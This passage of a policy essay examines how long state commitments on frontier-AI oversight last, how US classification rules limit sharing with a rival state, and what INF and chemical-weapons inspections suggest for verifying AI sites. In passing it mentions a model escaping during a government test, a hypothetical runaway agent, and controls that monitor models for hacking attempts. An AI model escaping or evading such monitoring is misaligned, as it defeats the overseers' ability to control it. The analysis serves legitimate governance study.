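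Funding is another weak point. Congress funds most agencies a year at a time, and officials generally may not commit money Congress has not yet provided. A contract described as lasting five years is therefore often a one-year contract with four options to extend, which the government can decline. CAISI also gets its budget a year at a time.

Executive orders are easier still to undo, because a president can revoke a predecessor's order with a signature. The access process under Executive Order 14409 has no more protection from this than Biden's reporting scheme had. Either side can stop participating in a memorandum without revoking it.

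### What keeps them going

A multi-year contract offers some protection, because a new government would have to decide to end it. But OpenAI's defence agreement runs only to June 2027, about 19 months before the next presidential inauguration. T-Mobile's security agreement, which rested on a statute, proved more durable. The company signed it during Trump's first term, and the government was still enforcing it under Biden.

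Staff and routines can matter as much as legal form. The 1988 agreement on missile launch notices was an executive agreement that the US Senate never voted on, yet it outlasted the Soviet Union. When Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in February 2023, it said it would keep sending the notices. By then military staff had been handling them for almost 35 years, and both sides still had the same reason to want them. The routines between AI developers and testing institutes are barely two years old, and the staff keep leaving. The October practices ask developers to report control incidents to CAISSI and to the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Both offices have also changed names recently.

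The companies' own interest may be the strongest support for these arrangements. OpenAI and Anthropic could have dropped the testing agreements in January 2025, when the new administration was openly hostile to AI regulation, but they didn't. The safety commitments that leading developers made to Biden in 2023 also outlived his executive order on AI, at least on paper. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) records that the companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, whoever was president. However, where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only models that are more powerful overall than the company's best model at the time.

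### When the company changes its mind

A developer's interests can shift without an election. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported. Under its revised Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for this change is that a pause by one company may hand the lead to a less careful one.

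The pledge was one of the best-known safety promises in the industry, and Anthropic could remove it because the company had written it. If State A had cited the pledge to reassure State B, that reassurance would have failed without any action by State A's government. The new policy is built around safety roadmaps and risk reports, so it may give State B more information, but it also gives State B less reason to think that the company will stop if the risks turn out to be serious.

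### The White House accord as a test

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". It sets out four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, including for attempts to hack or enter other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether someone fixes the problems it finds;
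- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the reports of both.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties and names no federal agency to supervise it, as Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out. In early November, AP reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

The accord now has some deadlines. Officials met the signatories on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the deadlines from the White House statement. The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place, and that by 31 January 2027 they would have minimum standards for those controls. The commitment on the board committee is softer, as each company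 "will aim to" have it meet by 31 January.

Unenforceable promises often have no deadlines, so dates within ten weeks of the signing are a good sign. Outsiders can also check some of them, such as whether Meta has named an auditor by New Year. Missing a date would carry no legal consequence, though, and the promises will be harder to keep when an auditor finds something that would delay a profitable release.

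The courts could also restrict the companies' cooperation, even if the president and all six signatories wanted it to continue. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring note that this could raise antitrust concerns, as plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

The accord would be of limited use for the sample promise even if every company fully complied. The auditors and the internal team report to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires a company to tell the government about a training run, a test result or an incident, so State A would have nothing new to pass on.

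### How much State B should discount the promise

Suppose an arrangement has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each year, whatever happened in earlier years. Its chance of lasting four years is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. Small differences in the yearly rate add up quickly:

| Yearly survival | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 49% | 24% | 6% |
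| 80% | 64% | 41% | 17% |
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% |
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 66% |

The 80 per cent figure is an assumption, but the short American record is roughly consistent with it. Biden's reporting duty lasted about 15 months, and the secure-software attestations lasted three years and four months. The testing agreements are still running after about 27 months. Two of the three arrangements therefore ended in just under seven years of combined operation, which implies a yearly survival rate of about 75 per cent. Three cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the software attestations did not concern AI.

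The risk also probably varies from year to year. If an arrangement had a 95 per cent chance of surviving an ordinary year and a 50 per cent chance of surviving a year with a new president, its chance of lasting a four-year term and the handover would be about 43 per cent, almost the same as before. But State B could be fairly confident for the first three years and should worry mainly about the fourth. The dismissal of Burns and the end of the model reports suggest that 95 per cent may be too high for an ordinary year.

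Part 1 of the sample promise requires every developer to keep participating. If five developers have separate agreements, each with an 80 per cent chance of lasting a year, and the agreements fail independently, the chance that all five last the year is about 33 per cent. The failures are probably not independent, because a hostile new president would threaten all five agreements at once and a friendly one might keep them all. The true figure is therefore likely between 33 and 80 per cent.

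A promise with a 41 per cent chance of lasting four years is still worth having for State B, because a notice that arrives in 2027 is useful even if the scheme collapses in 2029. If the scheme has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each year, State B can expect about 2.4 full years of reports out of four. It should be willing to give something of similar duration in return, such as its own reports for as long as State A's continue. It would be unwise to give up anything it couldn't get back, or to cut the intelligence work it would need if the reports stopped.

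An arrangement survives a change of government only if the information still arrives. Both companies are still in the 2024 testing agreements, but if CAISI's renegotiation removed a duty that State B was relying on, the arrangement failed for State B that day, and State B would have had no way of knowing. If notices stop, State B also can't tell whether no developer has started a large run, an agreement has lapsed, or State A is hiding something. It is likely to suspect concealment, even when a new official in State A has simply let a memorandum expire.

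## How classification blocks the passing of information to other states

Even if a developer tells its government everything it promised to disclose, the government's own secrecy rules may prevent it from passing the information to State B. In the United States, whether those rules apply depends largely on who produced the information. For example, a company can publish a test score that might be classified if a government official had measured it.

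### What the government can classify

The main rules are in Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009. According to the text in the Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), an official may classify information only if four things are true:

1. The official has the authority to classify, from the president or through a chain of delegation.
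2. The government owns or controls the information, produced it, or had someone else produce it.
3. It falls into one of eight categories, such as weapons systems, intelligence activities, or the capabilities and vulnerabilities of systems that matter to national security.
4. The official can describe the damage that a leak could reasonably be expected to cause.

A developer's record of its own test normally fails the second condition, even if the result is alarming. The order doesn't define "control", but under it a contractor's files are government records if the contract puts them under an agency's control. A defence contract could therefore bring some of a developer's files into the classification system.

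The main exception is nuclear weapons, which the order leaves to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act treats data on weapon design as secret regardless of who owns it. A developer that tests whether its model can help design a nuclear bomb may therefore produce secret data itself.

Officials may not classify information to hide mistakes, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. If a model escaped during a government test, as happened to UK AISI in July, American officials could not classify the details just to spare themselves embarrassment in front of State B. They could probably still justify classifying them, because an escape usually reveals a weakness in a computer system.

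### One score on two paths

Suppose a developer gives its new model 200 hacking tasks and the model completes 130, or 65 per cent. The developer ran the test on its own computers and at its own expense, so no official can classify the result. The developer can publish the score in a system card, which State B can read online.

The developer might instead send the score to a government testing institute in confidence. The company's own copy would remain unclassified, but an official could classify the copy in the government's files because the government controls it. Under the order, an organisation can be a "confidential source" if it gives the government national security information in confidence.

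Suppose the NSA gives the same model its own hacking tasks and also gets 65 per cent. The government produced this score, so it meets the second condition from the start. An official marks it Secret. Under Order 14409, published in the Federal Register, the NSA may share such assessments with developers "as appropriate", but only employees with a clearance and a need to know could read them. If one of those employees copies the score into an internal report, that part of the report becomes Secret too. An official who can't set an earlier release date must normally classify the score for ten years, by which time the model will probably be obsolete.

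Information can also become classified when officials combine it. Five developers might each tell the government when their next large training run will start. Each date alone may not be sensitive, but a table of all five could show when the country expects its next jump in capability. The order allows officials to classify a compilation if it reveals something that the separate items do not. This is a problem for Part 1 of the sample promise, because State B wants a full list of training runs.

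A contractor who produces information and believes it needs classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. If an engineer found that an agent had escaped from a military test, the 72-hour incident deadline in Part 3 could pass 27 days before the agency had to decide.

### Restrictions on unclassified information

When a defence contract involves classified work, the department attaches a security specification (DD Form 254). It sets out what classified information the contractor may handle and which classification guides apply. A guide lists the facts about a subject that officials have already decided to classify. If a guide covered the failure rate of a military model, a developer that measured the rate under the contract would be producing classified information for the government.

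Much of what remains is "controlled unclassified information". The White House's *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2010), another of Obama's orders, set common rules for unclassified information that laws, regulations or government-wide policies still protect. A company's trade secrets can fall into this group once an agency holds them. Agencies can mark such information as closed to foreign governments.

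The contract may also restrict the developer. Under DFARS 252.204-7000, *Disclosure of Information* (2016), a contractor may not release unclassified information about the contract, or about "any program related to this contract", to anyone outside its organisation. The restriction does not apply if the contracting officer approves the release in writing, the information is already public, or the officer has determined in writing that the work is fundamental research. The contractor must request approval at least 10 business days before the release and include a similar restriction in its subcontracts.

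Under *Additional contract clauses*, another part of the DFARS, contracting officers use this clause when a contractor will see or generate unclassified information that may be unsuitable for public release. The parties can also include it in an other transaction agreement such as OpenAI's. Textron Systems' *Tailored FAR and DFARS Clauses Incorporated Into Agreement* contains an adapted version in which an "Agreement Officer" gives the approval.

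A general safety test on a model that the developer sells to everyone probably falls outside the clause. But "any program related to this contract" is broad, and a cautious company lawyer would ask first. The clause still allows for a promise to State B. When the Department of Defense revised the clause in 2013, it kept the officer's general power to approve releases, after a commenter pointed out that the new rule did not cover every case, such as a court ordering a contractor to hand over documents. An officer could use the same power to approve a defined set of reports in advance.

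### Who would have to agree

Foreign disclosure approval is the official decision that specific classified or controlled information may go to a specific foreign government. For classified military information, the United States has a National Disclosure Policy and a committee, led by the Department of Defense, that rules on exceptions. Officials ask, among other things, whether the release would benefit the United States and whether the recipient would protect the information about as well as the United States does. A rival might pass the first test but would struggle with the second, since the United States is protecting the information from the rival's own military and spies. Intelligence has a separate approval process under the Director of National Intelligence.

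Sharing information with China faces another obstacle, a 1999 law that limits American military contacts with the Chinese armed forces. The law lists "release of classified or restricted information" among the subjects that could make a contact unlawful. Diplomats could avoid that law by running the incident channel themselves.

The number of people who must agree grows as the score moves further into government:

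| Information | Who would have to agree before State B receives it |
|---|---|
| The developer's own score, with no government contract | The developer, and the Commerce Department if export controls cover the details |
| The same score, given to a testing institute in confidence | The developer and the institute |
| A score that the developer produced under a defence contract | The contracting officer and usually the developer, plus foreign disclosure officials if the score is classified or controlled |
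| The NSA's score on a classified test | The NSA and foreign disclosure officials, or the president, and also the developer if the message would reveal something that the government promised to keep confidential |

The president can overrule the officials in the last row but cannot consent on the developer's behalf. Order 13526 allows an agency to pass another agency's secrets to a foreign government if the president directs it or the agency that produced the secrets consents.

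The order also has an emergency rule that might help with Part 3. To respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland, an agency head may disclose classified information to people not normally eligible to see it. The wording does not exclude foreigners. If a runaway agent were about to shut down hospitals in State B, an official could use this rule to warn State B within minutes. An incident like the Medicare breach, which put nobody in danger, would have to go through the ordinary process.

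Secrecy also affects State B's replies. If State B reports an incident in confidence, its report becomes "foreign government information", and under the order, leaking it is presumed to damage national security. State A might then be unable to show the report to the developer best able to explain the incident.

### The classified benchmark and the unpublished framework

The clearest current example is the classified benchmark that determines which models the access process under Order 14409 covers. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* points out that the government can't openly share the criteria, so even the industry may not know what to expect. State B would know even less. If State A told it that a model had fallen below the threshold, State B could not tell whether the model was harmless or the threshold was high.

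The order makes the benchmark secret but does not require secrecy for the access framework that officials completed in August 2026. Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), relying on Axios, describes the framework as classified, but no published official statement confirms this. The administration could release the framework at any time unless it is classified, in which case release would first require a formal decision.

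A lawsuit has produced little so far. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that Protect Democracy, an American advocacy group, sued to enforce its request for information about the framework. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government handed over 132 pages in September with nearly everything blacked out. The redactions don't prove that the framework is classified, because agencies may also withhold internal deliberations and companies' secrets.

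The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published that day, lists questions about it that outsiders could not answer, including whether it bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The CNA report on the White House's meeting with developers on 3 December covers deadlines and cryptography but mentions no plan to publish the framework.

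The administration's treatment of Britain gives some idea of its attitude to sharing information with other states. In September the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, saying that only a set of American organisations could use it, but UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

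The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had then dropped the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carries a Reuters summary of that report. Neither the White House nor the two companies had answered Reuters' questions. The evidence for the reversal is therefore one newspaper's account, and the reversal doesn't show whether the framework contains a rule on foreign governments.

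The US government did not need to classify anything to delay Britain's access. The companies owned the models, and a request seems to have been enough to get Anthropic to comply. A rival could expect much stronger resistance than Britain, one of America's closest allies.

There is a reasonable case for some of this secrecy. Semafor's *View* argues that the review mainly gives the government a head start on what is coming, which could help with cyber attack and defence and is worth keeping private. That justifies hiding the test questions and perhaps the scores, but it is a weaker reason for hiding who may see a model and for how long.

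### How governments have released secrets to an adversary

The United States has given its main adversary secret military data before. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, included a memorandum listing each side's missiles and launchers of the types covered, with their locations and technical details. The Senate approved the treaty the following May. Reaching a signature took about six years from the start of talks in 1981, including a break of more than a year.

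The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) from 1982 to 1991, and it came into force in December 1994. Under the treaty, the two governments exchanged data on long-range missiles, bombers and submarines. They also gave each other exact coordinates and site diagrams, which they agreed to withhold from the public.

Deciding on disclosure took only part of those years, because the negotiators spent most of them arguing about which weapons to limit. Once the treaties were in force, each side updated its figures every six months. Officials did not have to decide again whether to share them, because the presidents and the Senate had already approved the categories.

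The total number of American nuclear warheads, which no treaty required the government to disclose, took longer to come out. The Atomic Energy Act gives the Energy and Defense departments joint control over the release of that number. In June 1994 the Energy Department, under Hazel O'Leary, released the totals for 1945 to 1961. The government did not release the later totals until May 2010, almost 16 years afterwards. The most recent of these was 5,113 warheads as of September 2009. The first Trump administration refused to release an updated total in 2019, and the Biden administration resumed publication in 2021.

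Governments can therefore share secrets with an adversary, but the first decision to do so needs a president's backing and usually takes years. A seven-month-old warhead total was still useful in 2010, but a capability score that old might describe a model the developer had already replaced. The missile data also belonged to the two governments, so no company could object to its release.

### Ways around the problem

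State A could collect the information through an unclassified body. The testing institute at NIST is the obvious candidate, since it publishes standards and belongs to a civilian department. But the government could still classify the institute's results, because they are government-produced information. The institute's agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and results from those tests would be especially hard to release.

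The security objection to keeping an institute away from secrets is that its tests would be weaker and its computers would be an attractive target. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. Ordinary office networks are usually easier to break into than classified ones.

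The developer could instead inform State B directly. State A would promise to permit the reports and to ask its developers to send them, and the facts would never enter State A's files. This could work well for incidents, since OpenAI itself wrote to the Australian government about the Medicare breach. It could also be fast if the developer sent the report to the right office.

The objection here is that company staff would decide what a rival learns. They might not notice that a harmless-looking detail revealed a weakness in a military system, and those with clearances might let slip something the NSA had told them. State B's officials could also pressure a developer that had customers there or whose staff had relatives there. The US government has already intervened to restrict foreign access to two Anthropic models, in June, citing concerns over "emerging and foundational technologies",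 according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. A developer would therefore be unwise to brief a Chinese ministry without written permission.

The most promising approach is probably to agree in advance what stays unclassified, which is close to what the missile treaties did. Officials could write a short form with fields such as the model's name, the test date, a broad band for the result and whether the safeguards were on. The developer would consent to those fields when it signed its contract, and foreign disclosure officials would approve them once. A duty officer could then fill in the form and send it within 72 hours. Order 13526 already encourages officials to put small amounts of classified material in a separate annex so they can share the rest more widely.

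In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) describes a similar division in export controls. For decades the government has published the thresholds, such as the key length at which encryption software needs a licence, and kept its assessment methods secret. She argues that officials could do the same for frontier AI by publishing the capability level that triggers a review.

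A public statement on 2 December 2026 shows what such a division can look like. The NSA and two other US bodies said that AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The three bodies had assessed the discoveries with the companies and saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but they did not name the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). Withholding the names was sensible because criminals could have used them. But a foreign government that read the statement would learn that American models had found weaknesses that might be in its own systems, and could easily conclude that the NSA now knew where to find them.

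The security objection to a fixed form is that State B could learn more from a series of answers than from any one of them. Suppose State A reports one model as "moderate" and the next as "high", and both developers publish their own scores. State B could estimate where the secret threshold lies, and would know which model was most worth stealing. Wider bands would make this harder, but State B would also learn less about the model.

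## Foreign arms-control inspectors at private defence contractors' sites

A written report to State B contains only what State A and its developers put in it. A visit, Part 4 of the sample promise, lets State B's own people look, but the site's owner has to let them in. The United States dealt with this problem from 1988 to 2001, when Soviet and then Russian inspectors lived in Utah and monitored the gates of a private company's rocket plant.

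### The posts at Votkinsk and Magna

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20. A factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals, had assembled the SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a permitted missile with a very similar first stage. The Americans in particular insisted on a permanent post outside such factories, according to the National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections*.

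The treaty's rights were mutual, so the Soviet Union also got an inspection post, at Hercules Plant No. 1 in Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made motors for the American Pershing II missile until June 1987. No other US defence plant has ever had continuous Soviet inspection, according to the official history in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*. Hercules hosted foreign inspectors largely because the US government wanted to monitor a Soviet factory. Similarly, one state might ask a frontier developer to host inspectors from another in exchange for a visit to one of that state's laboratories.

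Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union could each station up to 30 inspectors at a plant in the other country for up to 13 years. The inspectors could watch the exits day and night and patrol the perimeter, but they could not enter the plant, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. On 2 July 1988, Colonel Anatoly Samarin arrived in Utah with 21 other Soviet inspectors, and the first 24 Americans reached Votkinsk.

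### What the inspectors could measure and open

The Pentagon's new On-Site Inspection Agency worked with Hercules to put a double fence, nine feet high and two miles long, around 185 acres. Between 400 and 500 vehicles went in and out each week. The Americans had to declare any vehicle that could hold the longest stage of a banned missile, and that vehicle had to leave by a single road past the Soviet post.

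At first the inspectors used a tape measure and a fixed rod to check whether a load exceeded 3.68 metres in length and 1.02 metres in diameter, the size of the Pershing II's first stage. In December 1989 the two governments cut the length to 3.25 metres. The inspectors could measure a two-metre crate leaving on a lorry but had no right to open it, because it was too small to hold a banned stage. If a covered object was big enough, the Americans had to show that it was something else. The size limit protected much of Hercules's other work, since small items stayed closed.

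Votkinsk needed closer checks because the permitted missile was as big as the banned one. Under the inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, the Americans could measure and X-ray the missile canisters. They could also look inside a canister eight times a year, but the missile had to stay in it. The X-ray machine was not in place until January 1990, 18 months after the first inspectors arrived, and it caused a serious dispute between the two governments.

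Before the inspectors came, Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah predicted that they would be trained intelligence agents. Deseret News' *Work done* reports that he worried about other defence companies within the 31 miles the inspectors could travel. The protocol allowed such trips only for leisure and with an escort's permission, and the inspectors could not visit private homes. The United States could reject any proposed resident inspector within 20 days of receiving the list. All Hercules employees received training on the treaty and on security.

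Inspectors had to keep what they learned confidential unless their government in Moscow waived that duty, so the rule protected Hercules more from competitors than from that government.

The United States staffed its own post mostly with employees of Hughes, a defence company, which could supply up to 23 of the 30 inspectors under a $1.8 million contract. The team included technicians, translators and cooks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *25 Technicians ‘Willing to Sacrifice’ Will Go to the Soviet Union*. State A might also want company engineers on its visits, because few officials know what a training cluster should look like. But State B would then be letting in engineers from its own developers' competitors.

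### Why Hercules accepted, and who paid

The official account of the preparations includes little about how the government bound Hercules, and no contract terms. It mentions planning between federal officials and private contractors, and reports that the agency's director, General Lajoie, praised the company for its "cooperation" after a difficult start. Hercules still made rocket motors at Magna, so it probably did not want to quarrel with the government, its most important customer. Few frontier developers depend on the government that much.

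The inspecting side paid for its resident inspectors' food, lodging, transport and medical care, and for the site work it requested. In Utah the US government had an apartment complex with a swimming pool and a tennis court built for the Soviet team. It cost the Soviet Union $1.6 million, or about $53,000 for each of the 30 places. The Soviet side built housing for the Americans at Votkinsk on the same terms. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often brought up how the inspectors in Utah were being treated, so rudeness toward those inspectors could have made life harder for the Americans at Votkinsk.

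The arrangement lasted until the Russian inspectors left in 2001, by which time the Soviet Union had dissolved and Alliant Techsystems had taken over the plant from its original owner.

### Preparing a site and managing access

In 1990 the Department of Defense set up the Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program to help defence sites prepare for foreign inspectors. Its members included the CIA, the FBI and the departments of Energy and Commerce, according to the *Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program* (1996). Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP)* (2009), a contractor can ask for a team to advise its site, and the part of the department that pays for or administers the contract is responsible for any action affecting the site. GlobalSpec's *DoD Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP)* (2018) lists a newer edition of the 2009 document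 as active.

The programme's main concern is security. *Preparing Arms Control Treaty Inspection* advises facility managers to learn the inspectors' rights as well as their own, and to plan in advance what to cover. Under managed access, the host may cover, remove or restrict access to sensitive items but must still show that it complies. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists the usual techniques for its most intrusive inspections. The host may remove papers from an office, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking whether a listed substance is present. It may also let inspectors choose a number of rooms at random instead of inspecting them all.

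Inspecting a few rooms chosen at random keeps most of a site private while still giving inspectors a chance of catching a cheat. Suppose a building has 40 rooms and the inspectors may pick eight. If one room contains something forbidden, they have a 20 per cent chance of picking it. If four rooms do, the chance of picking at least one is about 61 per cent. The method therefore works best against cheating that takes up a lot of space. The inspectors also have to recognise what they find, which is much easier with a rocket stage than with a server.

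The US military still plans for such visits. The Department of the Air Force's *Implementation of, and Compliance with, Arms Control Treaties and Agreements* (March 2026) directs its security office to protect special access programmes, the most tightly restricted secret projects, from "unnecessary or inadvertent exposure" during inspections. Its staff can review a base's managed access procedures on request. A developer that agreed to host State B could use similar help, although the readiness programme's experience is with weapons and materials, not code.

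### Private chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, opened far more private companies to inspection than the INF Treaty did. Some ingredients of chemical weapons are also used in ordinary products such as inks and flame retardants, so inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit civilian plants. A member state that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection anywhere on the suspected state's territory, though no state is known to have done so.

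The main American chemical trade association helped shape the Chemical Weapons Convention and supported its ratification. Its members stood to lose trade if the United States stayed out, because the convention restricts trade in some chemicals with non-members. AI developers have no comparable reason to welcome foreign inspectors.

The legal difficulty was the Fourth Amendment, which protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal safety inspectors generally needed a warrant if a business owner refused them entry. A treaty does not remove that protection. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), four justices wrote that no international agreement can free the government from the Constitution's limits. Courts allow some inspections without a warrant in closely regulated trades such as gun dealing, but this exception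 probably would not apply to frontier AI, which has little federal regulation.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, officials must first ask the site's owner or operator for consent, which it may refuse for any reason or none. If it refuses, they can apply to a court. For a routine inspection they need an administrative warrant, for which they mainly have to show that they chose the plant under neutral rules. For a challenge inspection they need a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. Probable cause could be hard to show, since the state that requested the inspection may have based its suspicion on secret intelligence that it won't show to an American judge.

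The act also contains some protections for companies. An FBI agent accompanies the inspectors, but staff from the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies are not allowed to, so a company need not fear that a treaty visit will turn into a search for unrelated violations. If an inspector's leak of trade secrets causes harm, the company can sue the US government for damages. An AI developer might ask for similar terms, perhaps with copyright and competition officials excluded as well.

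The same law contains exemptions that critics say weakened the convention:

- The president may refuse an inspection that could threaten national security. The convention itself gives a state no such right over a challenge inspection.
- Chemical samples may not leave the United States for analysis. This protects companies' formulas, but other states then have to trust a laboratory on American soil.
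- Mixtures with low concentrations of some listed chemicals are exempt from reporting, so fewer plants are open to inspection.

Supporters saw these exemptions as reasonable protections for companies and military secrets, and the Senate might not have accepted the convention without some of them. The critics' best argument is that any other state can claim the same exemptions. If State A reserved a right to cancel visits on security grounds, State B would almost certainly want one too, and each would be most tempted to use it at the sites that worried the other most.

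The United States was slow to open its private chemical plants to foreign inspectors. They first visited one in 2000, three years after the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force, because Congress had to pass an implementing act and the Commerce Department then had to write the rules.

Without a similar act for AI, State A would need the developer's consent, which it could seek in a contract. In *Zap v. United States* (1946), the Supreme Court held that a navy contractor had given up his claim to privacy in business records that his contract opened to inspection, though it later vacated the judgment for other reasons. But those inspectors worked for the American government. A developer could reasonably argue that a general inspection clause does not cover a foreign delegation, so the contract would have to mention foreign inspectors.

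### A contract clause that limits inspection

One existing defence contract clause deals directly with international inspectors, and the Pentagon uses it to protect its own activities from them. In January 2009 the United States brought into force an Additional Protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. The protocol requires declarations about a wide range of nuclear work and can lead to visits by inspectors. The US government retained a "national security exclusion", which lets it keep inspectors away from activities that matter to national security.

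A company with reportable nuclear work sends its report to a civilian regulator. If it is also a defence contractor, DFARS's *252.204-7010 Requirement for Contractor to Notify DoD* (2009) requires it to notify the Department of Defense immediately. According to the Federal Register (2009), the department can then either carry out a security assessment to decide whether and how the IAEA may have access, or give written reasons for excluding the inspectors.

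Suppose a company studies reactor materials for an electricity supplier and for the navy in the same building. The clause gives the department time before an IAEA visit to ask for covers over the navy's equipment, limit the visit to the civilian rooms or exclude the site. Otherwise, the navy might learn of the visit too late to protect its project.

DFARS's *204.470-3 Contract clause* (2026) requires this clause only in research contracts and major weapons programmes that involve radioactive source materials or nuclear-power technology. A notice in the Federal Register estimated that ten contractors a year would have to respond, taking about an hour each.

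The department could easily write an AI version that required a developer to report any planned foreign visit to a site where it also did military work, and that let officials restrict the visit. This would be sensible at a laboratory that trains models for classified use. But the department has classified-network agreements with several leading developers, so it could claim an interest in many of the sites State B would most want to see. State B would learn little from a visit if State A had moved everything important to a building excluded from the visit.

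### Rocket motors and trained models

The inspectors at Magna could do their job with a tape measure because a Pershing II motor was large, had a known size and had to leave by road. Training a model produces no such object. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. It can also be sent over a network, which inspectors measuring lorries would not detect.

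Visitors also pose a greater risk to an AI company than to a rocket manufacturer, because a visitor who copied a developer's weights would have the product itself. A Soviet inspector who measured a rocket stage could not take it home, and he learned little from its length about how to build one.

It is also unclear which site State B's inspectors should visit. Hercules made its motors inside the fence, but an AI developer's engineers may work in one city while their model trains in a data centre a thousand miles away. If State A showed the inspectors an office full of people at laptops, it would arguably have allowed a visit to a "development site" without revealing anything useful.

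The length of the visit also matters. Soviet inspectors stayed at Magna for 13 years, but Part 4 promises only one visit. In a single day at Magna, they would have seen 60 or 70 vehicles, and Hercules could have waited until the next morning to send out anything sensitive. A developer could likewise pause a training run before the delegation arrived and resume it afterwards.

Other parts of the older inspection systems could still work, as the table shows.

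| Practice | Would it work at an AI site? |
|---|---|
| The owner's consent | Yes, if the developer and the data centre's owner both agree to foreign visitors. State A has no warrant procedure to fall back on. |
| A right to reject individual inspectors | Yes, and it matters more, because an expert visitor could learn more from a glance at a screen. |
| Escorts | Yes. Magna's escorts included plant staff, and a developer's engineers would have to join because officials may not know which details are secret. |
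| The visiting side pays | Only partly. State B could pay for travel and lodging, but stopping 100,000 chips for a day would cost $4.8 million if each chip-hour were worth $2. |
| Covers over sensitive equipment | Only partly. A cover can hide another customer's servers, but State B then can't tell what those servers are doing. |
| Measuring what leaves the gate | No for models and code, which can leave by cable. Yes for chips. |

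### Proposals for visits to data centres

Chips are the closest equivalent in AI to a rocket motor. With the chip counts and cameras that Scher and Thiergart propose, State B would learn how much computing power State A has at a declared site, but not what State A uses it for, since a rack of chips looks much the same whether it is running a model for customers or training a new one.

Another of their ideas is closer to the size rule at Magna. Inspectors would check that each small group of perhaps 128 chips had only a slow connection to the rest of the data centre, which they could do without reading any code. Text answers are small enough to pass through a slow connection, but training across many groups requires the chips to exchange far larger updates. For the trillion-weight model, one full exchange of two terabytes at one gigabit per second would take almost four and a half hours, and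 a large run may need many thousands of exchanges.

Researchers keep finding ways to train with fewer or smaller exchanges, so a connection that is too slow for training today may be fast enough in two years. The two governments would have to lower the limit from time to time, as they did with the length threshold at Magna. The method also suits only data centres that State A declares it is not using for training. At a site where a developer trains its models, a slow connection would stop work that the sample promise does not restrict.

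Baker and colleagues suggest equipment that could stay on site after the inspectors left. Network taps would intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors would measure things such as power use. A computer that both states trusted would compare these records with the developer's declarations, without showing the code or weights to either state. If a developer declared that a cluster was idle in March but it had drawn full power all month, State B would have good reason to question the declaration.

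State A would worry that the taps were spying devices, and State B would worry that State A had tampered with them, so the two states would have to examine every device together. Baker and colleagues say that much of the technology still has to be built or tested against determined cheating. Installation could be slow even with working equipment. At Votkinsk, the Americans took a year and a half to install an X-ray system that already had a commercial name and was authorised by treaty.

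Visitors might also want to test a model themselves. Scher and Thiergart describe a protected area on a chip that runs only code both states have approved. This would let State B run its test without seeing the weights and prevent State A from secretly changing the test. They doubt that existing chips are secure enough to withstand a well-resourced government. For now, State B would have to trust State A's hardware or bring its own, and a developer would be very reluctant to load its newest model onto a foreign government's machine.

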